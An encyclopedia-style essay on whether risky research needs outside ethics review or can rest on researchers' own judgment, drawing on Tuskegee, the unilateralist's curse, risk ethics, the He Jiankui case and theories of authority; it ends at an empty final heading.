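# External ethics review and self-justification in risky research and technology

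## What is the difference between justifying a harm and having the authority to permit it?

In an ethics review, a committee examines a planned project before it starts. The committee weighs the harm the work may do against the good it may bring, and can approve the plan, ask for changes or refuse it. Many countries require this step for medical experiments on people, and many have something similar for experiments on animals. Such a committee is generally called a review board. In the United States, a board for research on people is called an institutional review board (IRB); many other countries call it a research ethics committee.

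Much other risky work has no such step. People who write software or train AI systems, for instance, mostly judge for themselves whether their work is worth the harm it may cause. Deciding this from inside the project is self-justification. The alternative, external legitimation, is permission from a body outside the project that has the right to give or refuse it.

A case from New Zealand shows why justification and authority do not always go together. Douglas (2007), in *Ethics committees and the legality of research*, describes how researchers asked the country's ethics committees in November 1999 to approve an audit of the national cervical screening programme. Systematic errors in reading smear samples in one region had delayed the diagnosis of several women's cancers, and the Ministry of Health wanted to know whether the same was happening nationwide. Part of the audit required identifiable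 information from the national cancer register, which put the privacy of the people on it at some risk.

The researchers had good reasons. If the fault was nationwide, women were going undiagnosed, and carefully reviewing some records seems a small intrusion by comparison. Even if they had weighed this correctly, that would not have given them the authority to open the records themselves, and New Zealand's arrangements did not allow it. Ten months later the committees had still not approved the audit. The researchers withdrew the proposal, and nobody completed the audit as first designed. A ministerial inquiry later criticised the committees for holding up research that might have saved lives. The committees may have used their authority badly, but the researchers still lacked the authority to proceed without them, even if they had the better argument.

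### Harm, justification, authority and legitimacy

Harm is a bad consequence for anyone affected, whether or not somebody had a good reason for causing it. In *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, a commentary on a large computing association's code, Becker (2018) insists on separating the harm from the reason for it, since otherwise a person with a good excuse could claim to have done no harm. Becker also makes the much stronger claim that the justification cannot ultimately come from those responsible, which needs its own argument. Risk is the possibility of harm, and its size depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

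In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) describes justifying an act as showing that it is sensible, morally acceptable or both, usually by answering objections. A critic may object that a different study design would have answered the same question at less risk, or that, whatever the alternatives, the act violates someone's rights. Justification normally depends on an overall judgment of the act, so an act can do real harm and still be justified.

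Philosophers distinguish two kinds of authority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). One kind gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does for a patient. The other, practical authority, gives people a reason to do something, and this is the kind that matters for review boards. Most theorists think this reason does not depend on the merits of the particular instruction. If a board has authority, its refusal is itself a reason for a researcher not to start a study, even if the researcher thinks the board has misjudged it.

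Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which some institutions lack even though people generally obey their rules. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Belief matters in practice, because researchers who hold a board in contempt will probably not send it candid applications. But believing that an institution has the right to rule cannot be what gives it that right, because, as Simmons points out, a state could then create its own legitimacy by indoctrinating its subjects. From here on, unqualified "legitimacy" means the normative kind.

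Sheehan, Dunn and Sahan's *In defence of governance* (2018) applies the distinction to research ethics committees. It cites earlier work which found that the committees' decisions carry weight because of their position in an organisation, not because their members are morally wiser than researchers. That explains why people comply, but Sheehan and colleagues think the harder question is what justifies having such a system.

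Having the right to decide also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that John Rawls thought political institutions could be unjust and still legitimate, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice.

Simmons thinks that even a good enough justification does not by itself supply the right to act, at least for states. If outsiders imposed a state by force, and it then protected everyone and mistreated nobody, it would be doing what a good state should do. On the view Simmons defends, it would still have no right to rule those people, because they never agreed to it. Simmons concedes that this is the minority position and that most political philosophers now use the same arguments to show both that a state is justified and that it is legitimate.

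The parallel with research is imperfect, since a researcher who exposes people to a risk is not giving them orders. But the researcher is still making a decision for them, and the merits of the project do not explain why that particular person gets to make it. In *On Bosses* (2006), an essay published by Cato Unbound, the philosopher David Estlund asks, "What makes you boss?" Some people do have a satisfactory answer, but knowing best is not enough, even for the experts on a review board.

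### Four properties of a reviewing body

People often praise a review board as "independent" or "external" and leave it there. Four different properties tend to hide behind those words:

- The body is outside the project. Its members do not belong to the team that will do the work.
- It is independent of the project's interests. Its members do not gain or lose money, reputation or friends by the outcome.
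- It is able to refuse. If it says no, the project stops.
- It is entitled to refuse. If it says no, the project ought to stop, whether or not anyone can make it.

Each of these properties can occur without the others. A consultant from another firm, whom the team pays for an opinion and who hopes for more work, is outside the project but has none of the other properties. A statistician on loan to the team, with a fixed salary and no stake in the result, is independent but not outside the project, and can only advise. A laboratory manager on the team who owns shares in a rival drug might hold the only key to the freezer, and could stop the experiment by hiding it, but would have no right to do so. Suppose a law gave a veto to the team's own safety officer, whose bonus depended on finishing on time, and the management ignored every veto. That officer would be entitled to refuse (if a law can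 confer such a right) but would not be outside the project, independent of it, or able to stop it.

An outsider with no stake in a decision can still lack the authority to make it, even if nobody objects. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings in on a board meeting and proposes a date for the next one. The board members' silence doesn't count as agreement, because the window washer had no standing to make the proposal.

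The New Zealand committees were able to stall the audit over its legality, but it was unclear whether they were entitled to. The dispute was about whether the researchers could lawfully collect the information. The committees wanted assurances that they could, and even sought a court ruling, without success. The Ministry of Health insisted that the committees were not required to assess legality. Douglas attributes part of the delay to the lack of clear instructions.

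### From the investigator's conscience to prior review

The idea that somebody other than the investigator should decide whether an experiment may go ahead is fairly recent. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and their judgment set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The Code makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. Everyone who starts, directs or engages in an experiment must personally make sure of the quality of that consent, and may not delegate the duty. None of the ten conditions requires review by a committee, so the whole responsibility falls on the experimenters.

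The medical profession's own statement, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), also left the judgment to doctors at first. In 1975 the association added an independent committee, but only to comment and give guidance. In 2000 it added approval to the committee's role, at first "where appropriate". Under the October 2024 revision, committees should have the "independence and authority to resist undue influence", according to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024). "Authority" here could mean the power to refuse, the right to refuse, or both.

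In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He described 22 studies, many from leading institutions, in which investigators had endangered patients who often did not know they were in an experiment. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and some of the men developed rheumatic fever. The article did much to discredit the assumption that good doctors could be left to police themselves, though Beecher himself did not reject it. He thought consent was important but hard to obtain in full, and considered a conscientious and compassionate investigator the more reliable safeguard.

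### The Tuskegee study and its 1969 panel

While Beecher was writing, the United States Public Health Service was in the fourth decade of a study that severely tested this trust in investigators. The study had begun in 1932 around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama, as a six-month project to observe untreated syphilis in Black men. The CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* reports that it included 399 men with the disease and 201 without.

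Brandt (1978), in *Racism and Research*, used letters in the National Archives to reconstruct how the doctors ran the Tuskegee syphilis study. They told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", a local term that covered syphilis. They gave out ineffective drugs to keep the men's interest and described a painful diagnostic spinal tap as a special free treatment. From 1935 a charity, the Milbank Memorial Fund, paid about $50 towards each man's burial, which helped the doctors get families' permission for autopsies. When the army drafted some of the men and ordered them to start treatment, the Public Health Service gave the draft board a list of 256 men to exempt from treatment, and the board complied.

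The doctors knew the study was harming its subjects. A leading specialist had reported in 1932 that 85% of patients with latent syphilis did well with treatment, against 35% without it. In 1950 O. C. Wenger, one of the physicians involved, wrote that "we have contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives", and concluded that the doctors owed it to the dead to make the study as good as possible. This is a clear example of self-justification, because the harm already done became a reason to continue. Penicillin was generally available by the early 1950s, but the doctors did not offer it.

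After Peter Buxtun and others raised ethical concerns, the government's disease-control centre, which later became the CDC, called a meeting for 6 February 1969 to consider whether the study should end. The meeting ran from 1:00 to 4:10 p.m. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) contains the attendance list and a summary. The five committee members were two professors of medical subjects, an ophthalmologist, Alabama's state health officer and a staff member of the Milbank Memorial Fund. The centre's director also attended, as did several of its venereal disease staff and at least one person who had written papers on the study.

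The committee agreed that nobody would ever repeat such a study, that researchers could still learn medical facts from it, and that the men needed treatment only if they showed signs of active disease. Its members worried that treatment might set off a reaction that could kill men with heart or neurological damage. Brandt found that one doctor argued for stopping the study and treating the men. Another, J. Lawton Smith, said, "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it," and the committee's consensus was to continue the study.

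Judged by the four properties, this committee had serious weaknesses. Most of its members were outside the project, but their independence is doubtful, because Milbank had paid for the burials and the Public Health Service had warned Alabama's health department in the early 1940s not to treat the men. The committee could only advise, so it could not stop the study. It is also hard to see where it could have got the right to permit the study, since nobody had told the men they were in one. It was poorly informed as well. The meeting's summary put the number of deaths due primarily to syphilis at seven, while Brandt, relying on a paper the study's own doctors published in 1955, gives at least 28 and perhaps more than 100. The two counts may use different definitions, but a board that takes its facts from the people it is reviewing will tend to see the harm as they do.

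Later that same year, local medical societies officially supported continuing the study, according to the University of South Florida's *Tuskegee timeline*. The study therefore had a fair amount of legitimacy, in the sociological sense, among the professionals whose opinion the government sought.

Reviewers with better credentials might not have saved the men either. Five disinterested experts with a legal veto could have reasoned the same way and reached the same conclusion, and the study would have been just as wrong with their approval. Review creates a chance of stopping a project, but a project can pass review and still be wrong.

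The study ended only after the Associated Press reported it in 1972, when 74 of the men with syphilis were still alive. The government appointed the nine-member advisory panel, which found the study "ethically unjustified" even by the standards it thought fair to apply to 1932. The panel criticised the 1969 committee for having no lawyers and too few people from outside medicine, and for spending only three hours and ten minutes on so sensitive a question. But the panel, which reported no evidence of informed consent, missed the letters showing that the doctors had lied to the men about what they were taking part in. Brandt thinks this omission calls the thoroughness of the whole investigation into question.

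In 1974, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions that wanted federal health money for research on people to have a board review the research. Later regulations list what a board must find before it approves a study. The Act also set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report, published in 1979, names respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for such research. Many American boards sit inside the university or hospital whose research they judge, so they are separate from the project but not clearly independent of its interests. Douglas writes that in many other developed countries, review stayed largely informal until the 1980s, and that governments then built up committees independent of the research institutions.

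For one kind of work, then, the law requires permission as well as good reasons. Why it should, and how far the requirement should extend, is less obvious. Suppose a project's benefit is large enough to justify the harm, and the people running it have weighed that harm honestly. When, if ever, do they also need permission from outside? Beecher's preference for relying on a conscientious investigator looks naive after Tuskegee, but the committee of 1969 gives little reason to rely on committees instead.

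## Why not let practitioners judge their own risks?

People do most things without asking a committee first. A homeowner decides whether a tree can come down without hitting the neighbour's fence, and the law gets involved only if the tree hits it. Douglas turns this practice into a default rule that each person or institution should be solely responsible for making sure its own conduct is lawful and ethical, unless there are good reasons against it. "Responsible" here means only that the law or public policy instructs that person or institution to do the checking. There are exceptions, such as children, whose parents should share the responsibility.

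There are two main arguments for letting practitioners judge their own risks by default. They already know most of what matters about their own projects, while a regulator would have to find it out. If they also check carefully before they act, enforcement agencies have less to do afterwards. The gap in knowledge can be very wide in specialised research. A virologist may have worked with a strain for years, while committee members may first hear of it when they open the application.

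Douglas uses the default only to argue that ethics committees should not assess whether research is legal. The default is easiest to defend there, because researchers who break the law can end up in court and so have a strong incentive to check that their work is legal. Douglas accepts that ethical standards usually have no such sanctions behind them, and that without ethics review researchers would arguably have little incentive to meet them. So the default doesn't rule out ethics review, but anyone who wants a review board has to justify it.

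Some people defend self-judgment more strongly by claiming a right to do research. Under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for instance, scientific research shall be "free of constraint". The general idea is much older. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), Locke describes people as naturally free to order their actions as they think fit, "without asking leave", but adds that nobody ought to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. A right to do research seems to have the same limit. It protects the choice of a question and the publication of the answer much better than it protects what the researcher does to other people along the way. The right is therefore a serious objection to a board that refuses a study because it dislikes the likely findings, but a weak one if the board refuses because bystanders might get hurt.

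### Conflict of interest

An old argument against self-judgment is that nobody should judge their own case. Locke thought that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, and that someone unjust enough to injure another person is unlikely to condemn himself for it.

The case for a review board depends on three premises: people who run a project want it to go ahead, wanting this distorts their view of its harms and benefits, and someone who doesn't share their interest is available and would judge better.

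Hardly anyone disputes that researchers have a stake in their own work. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), write that clinical investigators typically want to do good research, finish it quickly, protect the subjects, get funding and advance their careers. These interests are all legitimate, but they can conflict, and the conflict may distort the judgment of well-intentioned people without their noticing. For example, an investigator in a hurry may recruit the subjects who are easiest to find when others would be more appropriate. To say that researchers' judgment may be distorted in this way is not to accuse them of dishonesty, and they can't rebut the claim by being sincere.

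The premise about a better judge is the weakest. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) calls the maxim against judging one's own case a misleading half-truth and points out that American public law breaks it constantly. Legislators set their own salaries, judges hear lawsuits about judges' pay, and agencies decide cases they chose to bring. Sometimes this is unavoidable, because someone must have the last word, and whoever has it will rule on the limits of their own power. Locke noticed a version of this problem in absolute monarchs, who "are but men", so a king who answers to nobody also judges his own case, with a whole population at his mercy.

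Vermeule thinks that even when an impartial judge is available, using one may not be worthwhile. For example, players call their own lines in the early rounds of local tennis tournaments because a referee for every match would cost too much. Impartial judges can also be less informed, since the people with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it.

Members of review boards know less than the applicants and have interests of their own. A university's board belongs to an institution that wants the grant. Some American boards are businesses, and critics described in the introduction to a debate featuring Emanuel (2006) object that their income comes from clients with a direct financial interest in approval. A board may also be too cautious if its members expect to be blamed for a death in a study they approved but not for deaths that a delayed treatment would have prevented.

 

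Vermeule argues that rule-makers should ask whether a conflict of interest is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it is worth the drawbacks. For a dangerous experiment, the answer to both questions is often yes, because competent people who gain nothing from the project are usually not hard to find, and involving them mostly adds delay and paperwork. The researchers can still share what they know and leave the decision to others. But this doesn't make the decision fully independent if the reviewers rely on the study's side for their facts, as the 1969 committee on the Tuskegee study did.

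A conflict of interest can also be addressed without moving the decision to someone else. The US Constitution lets each house of Congress expel its own members, but requires a two-thirds vote to guard against abuse. Research could similarly rely on compulsory insurance, heavy liability for injuries or a duty to publish the plan in advance. Emanuel and colleagues treat independent review as a procedure, and allow that other procedures might achieve the same ends. But liability works badly when the harm is irreversible, or larger than the people responsible could ever pay for. A conflict of interest gives the strongest reason for a veto beforehand in those cases.

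### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several researchers can each start a project alone, too many harmful projects go ahead, even if all the researchers care only about the common good and have no conflicts of interest.

One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people were in a position to introduce wild rabbits there. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. One landowner's favourable opinion was enough to cause this, however many others thought rabbits were a bad idea or would have thought so if asked.

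The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. In the model, each agent estimates the value of a project with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful project for a good one, and *N* agents judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

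If five independent teams each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and each acts on its own judgment, the chance that at least one proceeds is about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If they instead decide by majority vote and all respect the result, the project goes ahead only if three or more make the mistake, which happens about 6% of the time.

Requiring all five teams to agree blocks good projects as well as bad ones. If each team independently recognises a good project 80% of the time, all five will do so only 33% of the time.

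| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team may proceed | 67% | over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any one team can start a project, the team with the most optimistic estimate decides whether it happens, but if any one team can block it, the most pessimistic team decides. Adding teams makes the average estimate more reliable but pushes both extremes further from the truth.

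Suppose a single review board decided for all five teams and was no more accurate than any one of them. It would cut the chance of the harmful project going ahead from 67% to 20% at most, because there would be one opportunity to make the mistake instead of five.

That benefit shrinks if each team has its own board. Suppose a team needs both its own approval and its board's, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. Each team then has a 4% chance of going ahead with the harmful project, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 18%. Bostrom and colleagues note that where no international law applies, deferring to national law recreates the problem between countries, because the most permissive country is the most likely to allow the project.

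All of this assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently, which real teams rarely do, because they read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all five would be wrong together 20% of the time, and the harmful project would go ahead that often under every rule in the table. If instead they share one judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, a harmful project goes ahead 44% of the time when any team may act, and 13% of the time under majority rule. Correlation makes the curse milder, but it also makes voting less effective against it.

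Shared bias is worse. Suppose a whole profession is so keen on a kind of work that each team has a 60% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. Even if the teams' remaining errors are independent, a majority of five will approve it 68% of the time, so a vote among them would do worse than letting one team, picked at random, decide. Here conflict of interest adds to the unilateralist's curse, and it matters most that some of the voters come from outside the field.

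The unilateralist's curse is an argument for deciding together, but not necessarily for involving outsiders. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents could first share their information and reasoning, though people often still disagree afterwards. Each agent could also require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if the estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1, where 1 is the size of a typical error. Or agents could follow a group decision while keeping their own opinions, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, though groups are unlikely to adopt it.

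If a project is put to a vote, it's not obvious who should vote. Including only those able to carry it out skews the result towards going ahead, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of three capable agents favour a project that almost all of the millions affected oppose. They leave open who should have a vote, but it is hard to see why the two agents should get their way.

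The main objection to this deference is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have voted down. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have made history go better. An online post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats the passage as a concession that history counts against their view. This slightly overstates the concession, because they also suggest that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. They add that past societies may have been too deferential for unrelated reasons, in which case the curse would have moved them closer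 to the right amount of boldness.

In the table, letting any team act, rather than requiring a majority, allows about an additional 6% of the good projects and 61% of the harmful ones. The objection succeeds only if the good projects on offer would do, in total, more than about ten times as much good as the harmful ones would do harm. This is quite believable in publishing or ordinary software, where most bad ideas do little damage when they fail, but much less so where a single failure could be a catastrophe.

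Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at existing institutions. A chemist whose software finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects may well be the over-optimistic one among many running similar searches. The chemist should pass the molecule on anyway, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where there are no such stages: for small chances of extreme harm, in badly regulated areas and with new technologies. He thought future AI fell into all three categories.

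His example of extreme harm is gain-of-function research on influenza, which gives viruses new and possibly more dangerous abilities. When critics challenged it, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. Such reviewers are likely to share the researchers' errors, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement from the same number of independent reviewers.

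### The people who bear the risk

Someone who lives next to a laboratory might complain that nobody asked them about the work, even if the team has no conflict of interest, is the only one able to do it, and has correctly calculated that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Whether this complaint has any force depends partly on how one measures risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists the statistical expectation of harm, or probability multiplied by severity, among the common technical meanings of "risk". If that were all that mattered, the team could settle the question by subtracting the total expected harm from the expected benefits, regardless of who would be harmed. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that utilitarian weighing makes no moral distinction between facing a serious danger to gain some advantage and exposing another person to the same danger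 for the same purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares two options by expected deaths. One exposes a single person to a 90% chance of death, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The first has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has one, so minimising expected deaths means choosing the first. Many people would think that unfair to the person singled out. The entry argues that a reasonable ethics of risk has to distinguish between risks that people take voluntarily, risks imposed on people who accept them, and risks imposed on people who do not.

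The argument from standing builds on that distinction. Its premises are that people have a claim against others not to be put at risk without their agreement, and that a benefit to somebody else doesn't cancel this claim. If both are true, the team's calculation may show that the project is worthwhile, but not that the neighbour has to put up with it. Thomas Hobbes, whom Vermeule quotes, made the related point that if a man is allowed to judge his own dispute, however fit he is to do so, fairness requires that the other side be allowed to judge it too.

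Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk. In the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, the philosopher Smith uses the example of making toast. If people had a strict right against all risk, nobody could cook or drive without first getting permission from everyone nearby. Robert Nozick had raised this difficulty in 1974, when he asked how slight a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights.

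*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to keep such a right from forbidding almost all action. One is to set a threshold, so that only large enough risks violate the right. But a one-in-a-million chance of death, which seems trivial for one person, would mean about 8,000 expected deaths if imposed on everyone in the world. The other is to treat the right as not absolute and require those who infringe it to pay compensation. That may work for damage such as a broken window, but nobody can compensate a person who has died.

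Hansson's own answer seems more promising. Everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most sometimes travel by car. Making toast is also acceptable, since everyone may do it. A dangerous laboratory might qualify too, if its neighbours share in the medicines that such laboratories produce and the danger doesn't always fall on the same poor district.

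This answer keeps the right from being absurd, but it also weakens the case for review boards. Drivers judge the risk of each trip themselves, without asking permission, within a system of licences, speed limits and insurance that somebody else set up. Researchers in a field with good general rules could argue that they should be able to do the same, and for familiar risks they would often be correct. Prior review of each project makes more sense when the risk is so new that nobody has agreed to rules that cover it, or when a few people bear much more of it than everyone else.

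The most direct response to the neighbour's claim would be to ask the neighbour, not a committee. When the people at risk are too numerous to ask, or do not exist yet, somebody has to decide for them. But a committee's right to do so needs further argument, especially if reasonable people disagree about what the decision should be.

### He Jiankui and Barry Marshall

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA. The team wanted to disable a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but the team had also washed his sperm, which already prevents infection at conception. The edit therefore offered the girls little benefit and exposed them to the risk of unintended genetic changes. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three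 years in prison for practising medicine illegally. It found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and had acted for fame and profit.

The case involves a plain conflict of interest and also fits the unilateralist's curse fairly well. Many laboratories knew how to edit embryos, and in 2015 an international summit had concluded that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with them before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Nearly all of them held back, but it took only one team to start such a pregnancy. The fit is imperfect because the agents in the model make honest mistakes, whereas this case involved a forged approval.

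If the edits had worked perfectly and done no harm, He Jiankui's judgment of the risk would look better, but the girls would still have had a complaint about who made the decision. Their parents had agreed, which is normally enough for a child's medical treatment. But the consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project, and the girls may pass the changes on to descendants on whose behalf no parent had consented.

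The case is less useful as an argument for introducing review, because China already required it and He Jiankui got around the requirement with a forged document. Requiring permission does little to stop researchers who are willing to fake it unless someone checks that the permission is real.

Barry Marshall, a doctor in Perth, also went ahead without a committee's approval. He and the pathologist Robin Warren believed that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused stomach inflammation and ulcers, which most specialists blamed on acid and stress. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it. He became mildly ill, and a biopsy on the tenth day showed that his stomach was inflamed. The experiment supported their theory, though it did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers. The theory later changed how ulcers are treated, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

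Marshall wanted his theory to be right at least as much as most researchers do, so he too may have underestimated the danger. But he would have been the one to suffer for it, which gave him a good reason to be careful. That doesn't guarantee safety. Daniel Carrión, a Peruvian medical student, died in 1885 after having himself inoculated with material from a patient's wart. The curse also matters little here, since it concerns projects with significant effects on other people. If a hundred doctors could infect themselves, the most optimistic might well do it, but the other ninety-nine would be no worse off.

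Nobody else had much standing to object to Marshall risking his own health. Even the Nuremberg Code, which forbids experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable, leaves a possible exception for those in which the physicians are also the subjects. But *Helicobacter pylori* can spread within a household, and Marshall had a wife and children, so a committee would have had a much stronger claim to ask how he planned to protect them from infection.

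## What gives an outside board the right to decide?

The arguments against letting researchers decide alone are that they may be biased, that the most optimistic team may end up deciding for everyone, and that the neighbours may never have agreed to the risk. None of these arguments shows that a particular committee has the right to overrule anybody. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in one of the companies in a lawsuit has to step aside, but that doesn't give a fair-minded spectator the right to take over the case.

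A board's authority could come from its members' ethical expertise, from a law, from the public's agreement or from the fairness of its procedure. Refusing a study restricts the researcher, while approving one lets the researcher expose other people to a risk, so whatever entitles a board to refuse may not entitle it to approve. For instance, a charity can make its grants conditional on a board's approval. A researcher who takes the money has agreed to that condition, but the people next to the laboratory who could be exposed to the risk have not agreed to it or to the risk.

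### Ethical expertise

A board's right to decide might come from knowing better than the researchers it reviews. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, gives the best-known account of how knowing better could create authority. Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act more successfully on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. These reasons need not match what people want, since even a researcher who cares nothing for patients has a reason not to injure them.

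Suppose a researcher would get ten of fifty borderline decisions wrong, while a board would get only five wrong. Always following the board would halve the researcher's mistakes, but following it only when they agree would prevent none, because they would still be acting on their own judgment every time. Raz therefore thinks that a legitimate instruction should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, since treating it as one more reason to weigh would lose much of the benefit.

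Authority of this kind can hold over some people and not others. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Real boards claim authority over both a doctoral student running a first trial and a virologist who has handled a strain for twenty years. By Raz's reasoning, a board might have authority over the student but not over the virologist, at least on how dangerous the strain is.

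Martyn Hammersley of the Open University, a persistent critic of ethics review, doubts that boards know better. The Economic and Social Research Council, which funds social science in Britain, had widened the role of ethics committees to include judging whether a topic was worth the risks and whether the research design would work. In *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research*, Hammersley (2010) asks how any ethics committee could have the expertise to judge such things soundly.

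Ignorance of a field's methods is the easier problem to fix. *Ethical committee frameworks and processes used to evaluate humanities research require reform* reports that many British universities now have separate committees for invasive and non-invasive research, so historians don't have to explain interviewing to people who usually review studies involving blood samples. It is harder to say what counts as expertise in ethics, which Braun, Ravn and Frankus (2020) think the field still needs to define.

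*Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees* (Carreira, 2026) cites a study of 146 national ethics committees, 82.7% of which had a philosopher or bioethics specialist as a member. Such a member can spot a bad argument or remember how a similar case turned out. But Carreira also notes that a board's decisions involve value judgments that evidence alone cannot settle, and it isn't obvious that a philosopher makes these better than a nurse does. There also isn't much of a track record to judge boards by. People trust weather forecasters because they can compare the forecast with the weather, but a board that refuses a study never finds out what the study would have done. If it approves the study, it may learn whether anybody got hurt without learning whether the knowledge was worth it.

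Part of a board's expertise is knowing how to apply the rules. *‘Text-work’ in ethics review* draws on observations of nine meetings at which British health research committees considered seventeen applications. Members argued at length about a study's value, risks and benefits. On consent, which is at least as complicated, they mostly checked the documents for the right wording. "It needs the words ‘adult safeguarding’ in the document," one chair said. The sample is small, and all the committees handled research on people who might be unable to consent, so they may have been unusually attentive to the paperwork.

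A board could still pass Raz's test without any special ethical insight. It might be enough that its members don't share the researchers' hopes for the project, or even that there is only one board. Each team has a reason to prevent a harmful project, whoever starts it, and following a single board weakens the unilateralist's curse even if the board is no wiser than the teams.

Passing the test may not be enough, though. The philosopher Stephen Darwall points out that people might save more sensibly for retirement if they did whatever a financial expert told them, but that wouldn't give the expert a right to their obedience. A board of wise strangers seems to be in the same position. Researchers would be foolish to ignore it, but it's unclear why they would have to obey it.

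### Law and public agreement

The law can determine who makes the final decision about a study, whether the researcher is an expert or a student. *Research ethics committees* (McGuinness, 2008) describes how these committees grew from advisers into regulatory authorities. *'Text-work' in ethics review* explains that in Britain, a government minister, the Secretary of State, appoints the health service's committees. In the United States, boards get their authority mainly from the Common Rule, a regulation on research with people that many federal agencies share. If a board rejects a study covered by the rule, the university's president cannot approve it.

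A law can put the board in charge, but how well that justifies the board's power depends on the law itself. If a legislature gave the veto to a committee of the sponsor's relatives, the committee would have legal authority, but most people would deny that it had the moral right to decide. The law also has to cover the project. The Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or pay for, so privately funded researchers can fall outside it unless another law applies or their institution extends the rule to everyone.

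Delegation can also compromise the independence that makes a board worth having. Hammersley noticed that the British funding council wanted committees to get their authority through the university's usual governance and also to be free from the university's undue influence. He treats this as an ambiguity in the rules. The two requirements can be compatible, since governments appoint judges who then rule against them. But judges usually have secure posts and salaries that the government can't easily cut, whereas a lecturer on a university's ethics committee may need the same university's support for a promotion.

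A democratic law has the further advantage that the people at risk may have had a vote. If a laboratory's neighbours helped elect the legislature that set up the board, the board's permission is partly theirs, though only in a very weak sense. Nobody votes on a particular experiment, and children, foreigners and future people, all of whom an escaped virus can reach, don't vote at all.

Another way to involve the people affected is to put some of them on the board. *Grounding ethical governance* (Palmer, 2025) describes a local board in Bexley, south-east London, that oversaw an oral history of unpaid carers of people with a mental illness, and included unpaid carers among its members. They would probably notice if a question might humiliate another carer, while a professor of medicine might miss it. But they could not agree to anything on other carers' behalf unless those carers had chosen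 them to do so. A carer on a board is better understood as a source of knowledge, and even then the other members have to listen. Carreira warns that mixed committees without suitable training and procedures may defer to the members with the best scientific credentials.

Not everyone affected by research should have a veto over it. Some research is meant to expose people. Hammersley quotes the funding council's guidance, under which a study may legitimately oppose the interests of the organisations in it if it aims to reveal exploitation. The managers of an abusive care home have a great deal at stake in a study of it, but it would be absurd to let them stop the study. Some principle has to separate the interests that count from those that don't, and a vote among the people affected would not provide one.

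### The argument from reasonable disagreement

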